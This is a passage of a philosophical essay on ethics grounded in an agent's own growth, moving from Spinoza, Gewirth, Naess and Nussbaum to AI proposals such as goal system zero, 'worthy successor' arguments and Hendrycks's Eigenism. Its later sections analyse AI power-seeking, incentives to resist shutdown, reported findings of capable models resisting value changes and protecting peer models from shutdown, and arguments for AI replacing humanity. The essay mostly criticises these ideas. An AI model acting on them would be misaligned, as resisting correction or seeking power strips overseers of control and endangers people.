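| A much stronger agent seizes everything | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If two agents are equally strong, each does better by cooperating than by fighting. If one becomes strong enough to seize everything safely, it can have 9 instead of the 6 it gets by cooperating, so the pursuit of its own growth gives it a reason to do so. Neither agent aims to increase the total, so its fall from 12 to 9 doesn't count against the seizure.

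The weaker agent loses its protection before the stronger one is certain to win. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leads to a fight that leaves each side with 2. The attacker can expect 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 7*p*, which is more than 6 once *p* is above 4/7 (about 57 per cent).

The stronger agent may not need to attack. If the two can divide the 12 units however they like, it can threaten to seize everything unless it gets at least 9. The weaker agent gets at most 3, and accepts because 3 is better than nothing. They still cooperate, but on terms most people would call exploitation.

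Dealing with the same neighbour for years protects the weaker party only sometimes. A raider who kills a farmer gets one harvest, so he might do better to trade. But a raider who can come back every autumn gets 9 a year by robbing the farmer instead of 6 by trading, so he has reason to keep the farmer alive and go on robbing him. Weak agents can also join forces. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by combining with others. This is often true of human beings, who all have to sleep, but it is not true of hens against farmers.

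### Spinoza on animals

Spinoza himself applied this reasoning to animals. In the first scholium to 4p37, he attributes the law against slaughtering them to superstition and soft-hearted pity. He thinks everyone's right extends as far as their power, so animals have the same kind of right over us as we have over them, but we have far more of it because we are far more powerful. He grants that animals feel, but he does not think their feelings should stop us from using them.

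Spinoza would not have said the same of weak human beings, since they can share our nature and animals cannot. But this protects people only to the extent that they resemble the stronger party. In the scholium to 4p39, which discusses how much a person can change and still be the same person, he remarks that a grown man finds the nature of infants so unlike his own that he could hardly believe he had ever been one if he did not see others grow up. An adult who seeks reasonable companions has a reason to raise a healthy infant, who may become one, but that reason does not extend to a baby with a fatal illness, who will not live long enough to do so.

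In the second scholium to 4p37, Spinoza relies on the state to keep the peace. Reason is too weak to restrain people's emotions, so the state threatens to punish anyone who injures others, and people hold back for fear of a greater injury. This works between citizens because the state is stronger than any of them. It doesn't protect anyone from a party the state cannot punish, or from the state itself.

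In 1751, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us regret provoking them. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Hume could appeal to humanity because he did not derive ethics from one's own growth. A self-expansion ethicist needs some other way to protect such creatures.

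### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that even a purely selfish agent contradicts itself if it denies other agents their rights. Like Katsafanas, he started from what every agent is committed to just by acting. But he assumed much less about agents, only that they want to succeed in what they do.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards the purpose as good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving. This is as true of a burglar as of a nurse. Whatever her purposes are, she needs freedom, which means control over her behaviour through her own unforced choices. She also needs well-being, which Gewirth divides into three levels:

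- Basic well-being is what she needs in order to act at all, such as life, health and food.
- Nonsubtractive well-being is what keeps her capacity to act from shrinking, such as not being robbed or lied to.
- Additive well-being is what expands that capacity, such as education, income and self-esteem.

Growth therefore appears in Gewirth's theory as one of the things that every agent needs. From here the agent reasons as follows:

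1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

She reaches the fifth step because her only ground for claiming the rights is that she is an agent with purposes, and other agents have purposes too. Gewirth argues that every rational agent must *accept* that agents have rights, given the judgments she makes whenever she acts. He doesn't claim to deduce those rights from the facts, and he hopes in this way to avoid the is–ought gap. The rights include a right to help when a person can't secure the necessary goods herself and someone else can provide them without giving up anything comparable.

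If the argument works, it protects the weaker agent. Gewirth ranks conflicting rights by how necessary their objects are for action. The stronger agent wants to expand a capacity it already has, from 6 to 9, while the weaker one would lose everything and might not be able to act at all.

Bernard Williams makes the now-standard objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He discusses a simplified version of the argument that deals only with freedom. He accepts the last step, because if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give you one. He thinks the mistake comes earlier, when I move from needing freedom to claiming a right to it.

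Suppose I demand that you leave me free, and my demand is reasonable in the sense that it makes sense for someone with my purposes. To be consistent, I must admit that your demand to be left free is reasonable in the same sense, because it makes sense for someone with yours. But I can admit this and still consistently refuse to do what you demand, just as a goalkeeper can agree that the striker has good reason to shoot without having any reason to let the ball in.

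Gewirth's defender may say that if I don't forbid others to interfere with me, I permit them to, and I can't want that. Williams answers that I may not be making rules at all. If a legal system has no rule against something, we can infer that it is permitted, but where there is no law, nothing is either permitted or forbidden. I can simply defend myself. He quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who held that a tiger attacking him is in the right and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. Williams adds that if wanting something were enough for me to forbid interference with it, I could forbid interference with all my projects, which Gewirth would not allow.

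Williams also considers the powerful agent. He thinks that asking which rules people would make if they knew nothing about their own strength and position will persuade only those who already care about justice. Others will find it highly unreasonable to decide what to do by pretending not to have their advantages.

Deryck Beyleveld (1991) wrote a book classifying and answering the criticisms of Gewirth. In a later paper, *Williams' False Dilemma*, he concedes that the objection defeats the argument Williams presents, but says that this argument isn't Gewirth's. Gewirth starts from a requirement of reason, that an agent must take the necessary means to her ends or give up the ends, rather than from what agents happen to want. An agent therefore *ought* to defend the conditions of her agency, unless she is willing to let her ability to act suffer. If she ought to defend them, she ought to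 have what she needs to do so, which includes other people not taking it away.

In Beyleveld's account, Albert claims that Brenda ought not to interfere *in order for Albert to achieve his purposes*. Beyleveld acknowledges that this differs from saying she ought not to interfere for the sake of her own purposes. To show that each must nevertheless respect the other, he argues that both have the same reason to defend themselves, namely that each is an agent. Albert must then recognise agency as an authority that puts Brenda's will in charge of what happens to her, just as it puts his will in charge of what happens to him.

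I don't think this closes the gap. Two fathers may each have reason to pay for their own child's schooling because each is a father, but it doesn't follow that either should pay for the other's child. A principle can apply to everyone for the same reason and still give each person a different goal, as the agent-relative principle of growth does. So the stronger agent can agree that the weaker one has every reason to resist and still seize the 9 units.

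In *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Beyleveld (2011) offers a more modest argument for those who doubt this step. Suppose Albert already treats Brenda's need for the conditions of agency as if it were his own. Since he must accept that he ought to secure those conditions for himself, he must also accept that he ought to secure them for her, unless she doesn't want them. Beyleveld thinks that anyone who accepts the equal dignity proclaimed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights must reason this way. This argument is much stronger, but its premise of equality comes from the Declaration, not from Albert's interest in his own power.

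Beyleveld adds that this argument also justifies the disputed step. If Albert would have to grant Brenda rights merely by treating her need like his own, his attitude to his own need must already amount to claiming a right. But Albert accepts only that he himself ought to meet his own need. Applied impartially, this gives him a duty towards Brenda, but it gives her no duty towards him unless she is impartial too.

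Some critics reject an even earlier step. Donald Regan argues that an agent may value only a much narrower freedom than the one Gewirth has in mind. A monk who wants only to pray in his cell, for example, may not care whether he is free to travel.

### Making other people part of oneself

Gewirth treated Albert and Brenda as separate selves. Other philosophers have tried to protect people by expanding the self to include others. If my self includes you, harming you also harms me, and my own growth gives me a reason to help you.

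T. H. Green, a British philosopher whose *Prolegomena to Ethics* appeared in 1883, a year after he died, held that people seek their own satisfaction in everything they deliberately do. But a mother can't picture a satisfying future for herself in which her children are miserable, because her idea of herself includes her concern for them. Green thought the circle of people who share a common good had widened over history, from the family and the tribe towards all of humanity. He also thought people do not compete for the true good, which he identified mainly with good character. Henry Sidgwick objected that Green's idea of a perfected life also includes art and science, and that people do compete for the money and leisure these require. This objection resembles the problem that the example of the well in a drought raises for Spinoza.

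The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess widened the self much further. The profile *Deep ecology* describes him as a Spinoza scholar who coined the term "deep ecology" in 1973. In a passage quoted by Jacqueline Pearce, he says philosophers have traditionally described the self as maturing from an ego into a social self and then into a metaphysical self. Naess complained that this largely leaves out nature, and proposed an "ecological self" that identifies with other living things as well as with people. He did not equate this growth with gaining power over others, and in a passage quoted in Drengson's *Communication Ecology of Arne Naess (1912-2009)*, he denies that self-realization means making the most of the ego's "coercive powers".

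Naess thought that people with a wide enough self don't need a sense of duty to behave well. Kidner (2018) explains in *Arne Naess and Deep Ecology* that they will act from inclination, performing "beautiful" actions where others would perform "dutiful" ones. Naess once tied himself high on the wall of a fjord and refused to come down until the authorities dropped their plans to dam it. If he felt that the fjord was part of himself, this was closer to self-defence than to sacrifice.

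Suppose the stronger agent in this example counts the weaker one's growth at a fraction *w* of its own. Cooperating is then worth 6 + 6*w* to it, and seizing everything is worth 9, so it will cooperate only if *w* is above one half. Mild sympathy is therefore not enough to protect the weaker agent. An agent whose *w* is zero also needs a reason to widen its self. Naess answers that people with narrow selves underestimate what they are and miss much of the joy of living. This may be true of many people, but it probably won't convince a conqueror who enjoys his conquests, and the appeal to joy gives an agent without feelings no reason to change.

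The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood objected to widening the self even when people achieve it. In *Nature, Self, and Gender* (1991), she argues that deep ecologists keep egoism and merely enlarge the ego. Other beings count morally once the self includes them, and the self includes them by overlooking how they differ from it. She considers an activist who has come to think of himself as the rainforest protecting itself. He is supposed to adopt the forest's needs as his own, but if he and the forest are one, he could just as well treat his own needs as the forest's. Similarly, a father who sees his daughter's career as an extension of his own may sacrifice a great deal for it without ever asking whether she wants it.

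Naess's defenders reply that he never dissolved individuals into a single whole. Valera (2018), in *Home, Ecological Self and Self-Realization*, argues this against Warwick Fox, who thought Naess had moved beyond the idea of individual entities. Diehm (2002), in *Arne Naess, Val Plumwood, and Deep Ecological Subjectivity*, agrees that Naess escapes Plumwood's most immediate criticisms but finds that his notion of identification still needs revising. Diehm's *Arne Naess and the Task of Gestalt Ontology* (2006) points to a part of Naess's work that is less about enlarging the self than about seeing nature differently, so that its own value becomes clear.

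Naess also endorsed that value explicitly in the eight-point platform for deep ecology he wrote with George Sessions in 1984, which EuropeNow's *Self-Realization Beyond the Human* reproduces. The platform's first point is that the flourishing of nonhuman life has value in itself, whether or not it is useful to humans.

These replies clear Naess of much of the charge, but they don't help someone who wants to base ethics on the growth of the self. If "the forest is part of me" is literally true, the forest has no separate interests for me to respect. If it means that I care deeply about the forest, and the forest's flourishing is valuable whether I care or not, then its value was there before my self grew to include it. The widened self would then explain why Naess found it easy to protect the fjord, but not why the fjord deserved protection. Plumwood instead proposes a self that is partly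 made up of its relationships but respects others as distinct from itself. That seems to describe good parents and friends better than identification does, though this kind of respect is not a form of growth.

Even complete identification leaves the weaker agent exposed in one respect. With *w* equal to 1, the stronger agent compares totals, so it prefers 12 to the 9 that would result from seizing everything. But if it became efficient enough to turn everything it seized into 13, it would do best by seizing everything, because a self may sacrifice one part to benefit the whole. A patient with a gangrenous foot is right to let the surgeon remove it, but a person, unlike a foot, has a life of their own to lose.

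### Counting everyone's growth alike

An agent-neutral version of self-expansion ethics reaches the same totals without requiring people to identify with each other. In the original example, it forbids the stronger agent to seize everything, because a unit of growth counts equally whoever gains it. Counting growth equally can still favor some people over others, because agents differ in how much they can do with the same resources.

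Suppose there are 10 units of resources to divide between two agents. The first can turn each unit into 2 units of capability, and the second can turn each unit into 1.

| Resources for each | First agent's capability | Second agent's capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 and 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 3⅓ and 6⅔ | 6⅔ | 6⅔ | 13⅓ |

Every unit that moves from the first agent to the second lowers the total by 1, so growth is greatest when the second agent gets nothing. This doesn't require anyone to be selfish or violent. If the second agent accepts the principle, it should hand over its own share.

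The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had criticised utilitarianism in the 1970s with a similar example. He imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone else does. To maximise total utility, a utilitarian would give the disabled person less income than the other person, leaving him worse off because of both his disability and his income.

If extra resources become less productive the more an agent has, that gives other people some protection, but not enough. Suppose two agents share 10 units of resources, and the first agent's capability is twice the square root of its resources while the second's is just the square root. Their total capability is greatest when the first gets 8 units and the second gets 2, which leaves the second with only a quarter of the first's capability. Capability also often makes it easier to acquire more capability,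 as when a company uses its profits to build better machines. Where that happens, extra resources may become more productive the more an agent has, and maximising growth over a long period favours whoever grows fastest.

A defender could look for a fairer way to combine people's growth. John Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they will occupy. He thought they would rank societies by their worst-off position, a rule called maximin. In the table, maximin applied to capability selects the last row, because its minimum, 6⅔, is the highest.

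Williams doubts that self-interested people would choose this rule. If they could estimate their chances, they might accept a small risk of becoming slaves in return for large enough benefits. In the table, for example, someone with an even chance of being either agent would expect 10 units of capability from the first row and only 6⅔ from the last. If she only wanted as much capability as possible, she would gamble. Williams agrees with Rawls that slavery is unacceptable, but thinks this conviction comes from an ethical view of persons and not from the rules for choosing under ignorance.

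What people compare also matters. Rawls had them compare "primary goods", such as liberty, opportunities, money and the conditions that let people respect themselves. He thought everyone would want these, whatever else they wanted, and Mijic thought much the same of power. Williams replies that liberty is probably the only primary good necessary for pursuing anything at all, and that money matters more in some societies than in others. Comparing primary goods also overlooks the difference between the two agents. If the 10 units are income, maximin recommends an even split, which leaves the second agent able to do half as much as the first.

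### What each person is able to do and be

Sen responded in his lecture "Equality of What?" (1979) by looking past people's incomes to what they are able to do and be. This became the capability approach. A bicycle lets most people get about, but not someone who is paralysed, so giving everyone a bicycle doesn't make them equally mobile. Sen uses "capability" to mean the valuable lives open to a person, such as lives in which she is well nourished or takes part in public life. This is narrower than how much an agent can bring about, because it leaves out abilities that nobody has reason to value. Sen also distinguishes what a person can do from what she does. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could choose to eat.

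Martha Nussbaum sets out a more definite version in *Creating Capabilities* (2011). She lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, affiliation with others and play. A just society must bring every person up to a threshold in each. It can't make up for a shortage of one capability by providing more of another, or for one person's shortage by adding to what others have.

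In the distribution example, suppose an agent reaches the threshold at 4 units of capability. The second agent then needs 4 units of resources, and the first can have the other 6. The total capability is 16 instead of 20, but on Nussbaum's view, gaining 4 more units would not justify pushing anyone below the threshold. If the threshold were 8, the two agents could not both reach it, because the most they can both have at once is 6⅔. Nussbaum regards such cases as tragic because someone will fall short of what justice requires whatever we do. She thinks we should try to change the conditions that forced the choice. She leaves open how to distribute what remains once everyone is above the threshold.

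The capability approach and self-expansion ethics both hold that what people can do matters, and both would support teaching a girl to read. But the capability approach selects which abilities matter, and Nussbaum explicitly leaves the capacity for cruelty off her list. The approach also gives each person a claim of her own, regardless of how useful she is, how strongly anyone identifies with her or how efficiently she uses resources. Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories based on mutual advantage fail animals and people with severe disabilities because they make claims depend on usefulness.

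None of this comes from the idea that growth is good. Nussbaum appeals to human dignity. Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities and leaves the choice largely to public discussion. But people disagree about what dignity requires, and public discussion can go badly for a minority the majority dislikes. Nussbaum also has to set a threshold for each capability, and she leaves this partly to each country's political process.

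A growth ethicist finds it hard to explain why a woman with advanced dementia should get the several hours of care a day that she needs. The care won't make her more capable next year, and her nurses could do more for total growth by teaching children. On Nussbaum's view, the woman is entitled to be as comfortable, safe and connected to other people as her condition allows, even if nobody grows as a result.

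## What follows from making an AI's own growth the goal?

Nussbaum's thresholds limit what one party may gain at another's expense. An AI with its own growth as its final goal would have no such limit unless its designers added one. A few people have recommended such goals anyway. Others expect advanced AI to seek its own growth whatever its designers intend, and hope that it will count humans as part of itself.

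### Goal system zero

Richard Hollerith's goal system zero, which is related to Mijic's proposal, gives a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) two tasks. One is to make its "goal-implementing process" more secure and robust. Hollerith expected this to involve sending machines from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and gaining the ability to perform vast computations. The other is to refine the model of reality available to that process, mainly through physics and cosmology.

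A supporter in the 2008 discussion argued that ordinary human goals go wrong when an agent pursues them to the limit. If happiness were the goal, everyone should have a machine keep their brain in a happy state, and few people want that. An agent will need security and knowledge whatever turns out to be worth doing. That makes them look like safer goals, but it is a reason to want them as means, as someone might save money until she has decided what to buy. Neither of Hollerith's tasks requires the AI to find out what is worth doing and then do it.

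Neither task is specifically about people, either. The AI would have a reason to keep us if we made it more secure, and to study us as part of reality, but once it understood us well it could use our land for more computers.

Mijic did not want anyone to build his universal values into an AI. He wrote in the same discussion that it would be far too dangerous to base the goals of a self-improving AI on brand-new philosophical ideas, and that designers should focus on encoding the values people already have.

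### Where the AI would stop

Suppose an AI has to find a mathematical proof that is worth 100. With one server it has a 50 per cent chance of finding the proof, and each additional server halves the chance of failure. Each server also reduces the total value by 4, because of the rent and the inconvenience to other users. The table compares an AI that wants only the proof with one that also values each server at 5 for its own sake.

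| Server | Adds to the expected value of the proof | Net gain if the AI wants only the proof | Net gain if it also values servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 46 | 51 |
| 2nd | 25 | 21 | 26 |
| 3rd | 12.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| 4th | 6.25 | 2.25 | 7.25 |
| 5th | 3.125 | −0.875 | 4.125 |
| 20th | Almost 0 | About −4 | About 1 |

The AI whose only goal is the proof stops at four servers, but the other keeps adding servers forever because each one is worth at least 5 to it and costs only 4.

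A higher price would stop both. If a server cost 6, the proof-seeker would still take four and the other AI would take six. But a drawback restrains an AI only if it harms something the AI values. If growth is its only final goal, the AI gives no weight to other people's inconvenience, and the rent matters only because the money could have bought capability elsewhere. If the AI can take servers without paying for them or provoking anyone who could retaliate, it gives up almost nothing by taking them.

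An AI that seeks power only as a means can be dangerous too. If servers were free, the proof-seeker would keep adding them to raise its chances from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, much as Minsky's machine turns the planet into computers. Its designers could prevent this by having it stop at 95 per cent, and they would lose very little of what they wanted. But if growth is the final goal, any effective limit on the AI also sets back that goal.

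Shutdown works in much the same way. Until the proof-seeker finds its proof, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish the work. Once it has delivered the proof, it loses nothing by being switched off. An AI that values its twenty servers at 5 each would lose 100, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown whenever doing so would lose it less than 100.

The AI's designers might program in a bonus of 100 to make up for what it loses by being switched off. It would then try to get itself switched off when it had only ten servers, which it values at 50, and resist when it had thirty. To prevent both, the bonus would have to match whatever the AI stood to lose at every moment, including its expected future growth. In the 2008 discussion, one reader challenged another to think of a goal that lets humans turn an AI off without making the AI want to turn itself off.

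Some growth goals don't give a particular machine a reason to defend itself. An AI that promotes growth wherever it occurs could welcome a more capable replacement, and so could one that protects a process able to continue on other machines, as in Hollerith's proposal. But people often want to switch a machine off because it is doing something wrong, and they may want to replace it with a weaker system or not replace it at all. An AI with either goal would count that as a loss.

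### Do current models want power for its own sake?

An AI can end up with a goal like Hollerith's without anyone having read him, because training can produce goals that designers did not choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave each model pairs of short descriptions from a set of 500 possible outcomes and asked which it preferred. They asked each question in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

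They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility is not a fixed number but varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the difference between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If A's average is higher by exactly the amount under the division line, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. When no set of utilities fits the answers well, the model's preferences are incoherent, for example because it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

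They also rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and compared the ratings with the utilities. The models' utilities rose moderately with non-coercive power, and this changed little with capability. More capable models found coercive power less attractive, but they were also less willing to have their values changed in future. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, so the more capable models were less corrigible in this respect.

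These results are weak evidence that models want power as an end. The models had to choose, so even one with no real preference gave an answer, and a slight habit of wording could look like a value. Language models also learn from text in which people usually regard freedom and influence as good, and a model that repeats this opinion may do nothing to get either. Above all, an agent that wants power only as a means will also choose the outcome with more power. A better test would offer power that the model could never use, such as control of a data centre that stays switched off until engineers demolish it. An agent that wanted power only as a means would be indifferent.

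In *Eigenism* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and co-author of *Utility Engineering*, cites two later studies to support the idea that capable models show a kind of extended self-interest. He reports that a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, which he also co-authored, found that models distinguish better from worse states for themselves and choose among future outcomes accordingly. He also reports that Potter and colleagues found in the same year that models act to protect similar models from being shut down.

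A desire for one's own growth does not easily explain Potter's result, because a model gains no capability when another model survives. Concern for a wider group, or imitation of the loyalty that models have read about, explains it better. Ren's result is about how things go for the model, which an agent can care about without wanting to become more powerful. Thorstad's much simpler key collector is still the clearest case of an artificial agent treating a means as an end.

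### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, argues that the moral aim of advanced AI is to create a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. He calls the powers by which living things persist and act *potentia*, Spinoza's Latin word for power, and wants them to keep expanding beyond the human species.

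His criteria for a worthy successor are consciousness and autopoiesis, by which he means the ability to keep evolving and generate new experiences. An AI that only carried out instructions, or that grew without feeling anything, would not qualify. He also argues that most of what is valuable in the universe is still undiscovered, and that preserving the human species in its present form would therefore be a mistake.

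Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told them that consciousness, meaning the ability to have experiences and moral value, may be the rarest and most valuable thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

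One can accept almost all of this and still object to the idea of a *successor*, because humanity could create such an AI without being replaced by it. The argument supports replacing humanity only if humans and AI compete for something that the AI would use better, such as land or energy, and if nothing else counts in our favour. The example in which the more productive of two agents got all 10 units of resources relied on the same assumptions. Faggella's criteria avoid Verdon's problem with zombies, but scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. If we handed the world over to an AI that only seemed conscious, there might be no conscious beings left.

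The Vox article objects that value is always value *to someone*, and that humans are valuable to us. This explains why we may refuse to make way for a more impressive species, much as parents needn't exchange their child for a more gifted one. It answers Faggella's claim about bliss less well, because the AI's bliss would be valuable to the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* argues that anyone who says what determines value has to accept that replacing humans might turn out to produce the most of it, so we can't rule out every form of succession now. The commenter adds that we should think very carefully before making irreversible changes. I think this caution follows from Faggella's own premise that most of what is valuable is undiscovered, because if that is true, we don't yet know what a successor should be good at.

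Faggella has asked several philosophers what would make a successor worthy. His interview with Peter Singer, a utilitarian, is titled *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*. For a utilitarian who cares about joy, a successor would be worthy because of the joy it felt and brought about. Its powers would matter only as means to joy, so growth would not be the foundation of ethics. Faggella may be closer to this position than his talk of potentia suggests, since he would reject a successor with enormous powers but no experiences.

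According to The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Joe Carlsmith, who was an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when Faggella interviewed him, thinks of the successor as a civilisation moving towards greater wisdom rather than as a single heir. He sees AI as a set of tools that could help us think more clearly and do better philosophy. This view also suits Faggella's premise better than a handover to AI does. A civilisation still looking for what is good needs to be able to notice its mistakes and reverse them, which it can't do after giving control to a machine that turns out to be wrong.

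### Would a more capable mind be morally better?

According to Vox, people who share Faggella's view think AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it would therefore be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. "Morally superior" could mean that a being *matters* more than we do, perhaps because it has richer experiences, so that harming it would be worse than harming us. It could also mean that the being *behaves* better than we do. Many people think a human's life matters more than a mouse's, but this has not made humans kind to mice. If an AI is to decide the future of life, we need to know how it would behave.

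The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017) that a superintelligence might behave well. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Goals that are good for humans are too complicated to write into a program, so a superintelligence with complicated goals would have to learn them.
2. To learn such goals, it has to reason about them, for example by working out how several vague aims fit together.
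3. There are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's, and a superintelligence would see this especially clearly.
4. So when it tries to make its goals coherent, it will take other agents' goals into account too, and this is a kind of ethical reasoning.

The second step resembles a person deciding what she really wants from her career. She considers what her future self will want, though that self may be quite different from her. Petersen thinks a mind that can be copied and merged would find it arbitrary to consider only its own future selves. He concludes only that its reasoning could be ethical in this way.

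The standard reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, defended in *The Superintelligent Will*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Petersen can grant that a superintelligence with a very simple goal might be ruthless, since his argument concerns goals that an AI has to learn. But this exception is serious for anyone who wants to make growth the goal. "Maximise the number of servers you control" is easy to write down, and so is Klyubin and colleagues' formula for empowerment. An AI with either goal would not have to work out what it was for. Petersen's second step would apply only if someone asked the AI to "grow" and left it to decide what this meant.

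The third and fourth steps are doubtful even for complicated goals. An AI could accept that the boundary between itself and others is sometimes vague and still treat a particular farmer as clearly separate from itself, just as midnight is clearly different from noon even though there is no sharp line between day and night. It would need to know the farmer's goals to predict what he will do, but it wouldn't need to adopt them. A swindler knows what her victims want, and when their goals conflict with hers, she can achieve coherence by ignoring theirs.

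Mazeika and colleagues' results leave open whether capability improves behaviour. The more capable models showed less preference for coercive power, as one would expect if Petersen were right, but also less willingness to have their values changed. That resistance protects a model's values if they are good but makes them harder to correct if they are bad, and we may not know which they are.

### Could an AI's self include us?

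*Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, an essay on how an advanced AI would define its self, starts by giving up the hope that AI will be unselfish. It argues that competition will favour systems that try to survive, so we should hope for one that includes us in what it tries to preserve. The essay offers two "intuition pumps" and does not call them proofs.

The more practical argument is that a superintelligence that planned for thousands of years might keep other forms of life, including adaptable humans, as insurance. Ecosystems with many species recover from disasters better than those with few, and when an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, smaller and more varied animals survived. The other argument is that because an AI could replace its hardware and rewrite its code, it might decide that the only constant part of its identity is its striving to survive. It would then see the same striving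 in us and protect us as part of itself.

The insurance argument gives an AI a reason to keep humans in reserve, but not to treat them well. It might be satisfied with a few thousand people on an island, or with frozen cells. The argument from striving, by contrast, includes too much. Bacteria strive, and so does a rival AI that wants to kill us, so an AI that identified with all striving would still need to decide whose striving to support. One commenter also asked why recognising a feature of mine in someone else should make that person part of me. A hare has a heart, as I do, but I don't think the hare is me.

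Another commenter objected that a selfish AI would beat its rivals long before the benefits of cooperation appeared. The author answered that a superintelligence could foresee those benefits without waiting for evolution. But the author also assumes that natural selection will eventually shape superintelligence more than its designers do, yet advises them to train AIs early on to identify with all life. If selection is that strong, the training will last only if it helps AIs compete, and the author offers no test of whether it would.

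*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) looks for a basis for care in two conditions of having a body. Its co-authors include Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment. The two conditions come from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, limbs or decision-making process. "Being-towards-death" means that, unless the agent spends energy to prevent it, it drifts towards states from which it can never act again.

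An agent like this has to maintain itself, which Christov-Moore and colleagues connect with Spinoza's conatus. It also has a reason to seek empowerment. An agent in a terminal state has zero empowerment because every action has the same result. An agent with more influence over its future will generally be better able to avoid such states. The researchers call this pursuit of control a will to power, after Nietzsche.

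They suggest two ways for care to develop from there. An agent that has learned to predict damage to its own body can reuse this self-model to understand other vulnerable agents. Since it will eventually die, it may also extend its striving beyond its own death by helping others survive, and so expand its self to include them. They describe this as a proposal for a research programme. Simulations are still to come, and they leave open questions such as whether embodiment alone can produce robust care for others.

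An agent that understands another's vulnerability can use that understanding to care for them or to hurt them, as a torturer uses knowledge of anatomy. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also raise its own empowerment by forcing another to serve it, which lowers the other's empowerment. They expect the outcome to depend on the environment and on what the other agents are like. Mortal animals care for their own young, but they also eat other animals' young. And an AI that must spend its energy avoiding terminal states has, in effect, a reason to avoid being switched off. If it could be restarted from a backup, being switched off would not be terminal and it would have less reason to avoid it, but it would also be less mortal, and its mortality was supposed to be the source of its care.

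### Hendrycks's equation

Hendrycks's *Eigenism* is the most exact of these proposals. (*Eigen* is German for "own".) He thinks identity comes in degrees, and that an agent should care about others to the extent that they carry its pattern of memories, values and relationships. For an agent with pattern *u*, the quantity to maximise is

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is the wellbeing of an individual *i* and c(i), its connectedness, is the share of the agent's pattern that *i* carries. Egoism is the special case in which c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else. Utilitarianism is the case in which c is 1 for everybody who can feel.

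Hendrycks measures connectedness by dividing the pattern into independent pieces of information and splitting the credit for each piece equally among all who carry it. Suppose an AI's pattern contains 100 bits. It shares 80 bits of general knowledge with 999 other people and AIs, so each of the thousand gets credit for 0.08 bits. It shares 10 bits of private history with a woman called Anna, so each of them gets credit for 5. The last 10 bits belong to the AI alone.

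| | General knowledge | History with Anna | The AI's alone | Connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0.08 | 5 | 10 | 0.1508 |
| Anna | 0.08 | 5 | 0 | 0.0508 |
| A stranger | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.0008 |

Anna counts for about a third as much as the AI itself and over sixty times as much as a stranger. A researcher from an AI company told a Vox reporter that he could accept human extinction because AIs learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is little consolation on Hendrycks's measure, because each carrier gets almost no credit for text that every AI has absorbed.

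Hendrycks therefore recommends "identity engineering", in which an AI builds a long, private history with particular people, so that losing them would mean losing part of itself. He considers personalisation and privacy to be safety measures. He thinks a single model that serves hundreds of millions of people in the same way is dangerous, because it is close to nobody. He expects that if many AIs had human partners, they would join together against any AI that attacked humanity. He adds that other AIs will be less willing to trust an AI that discards weaker partners.

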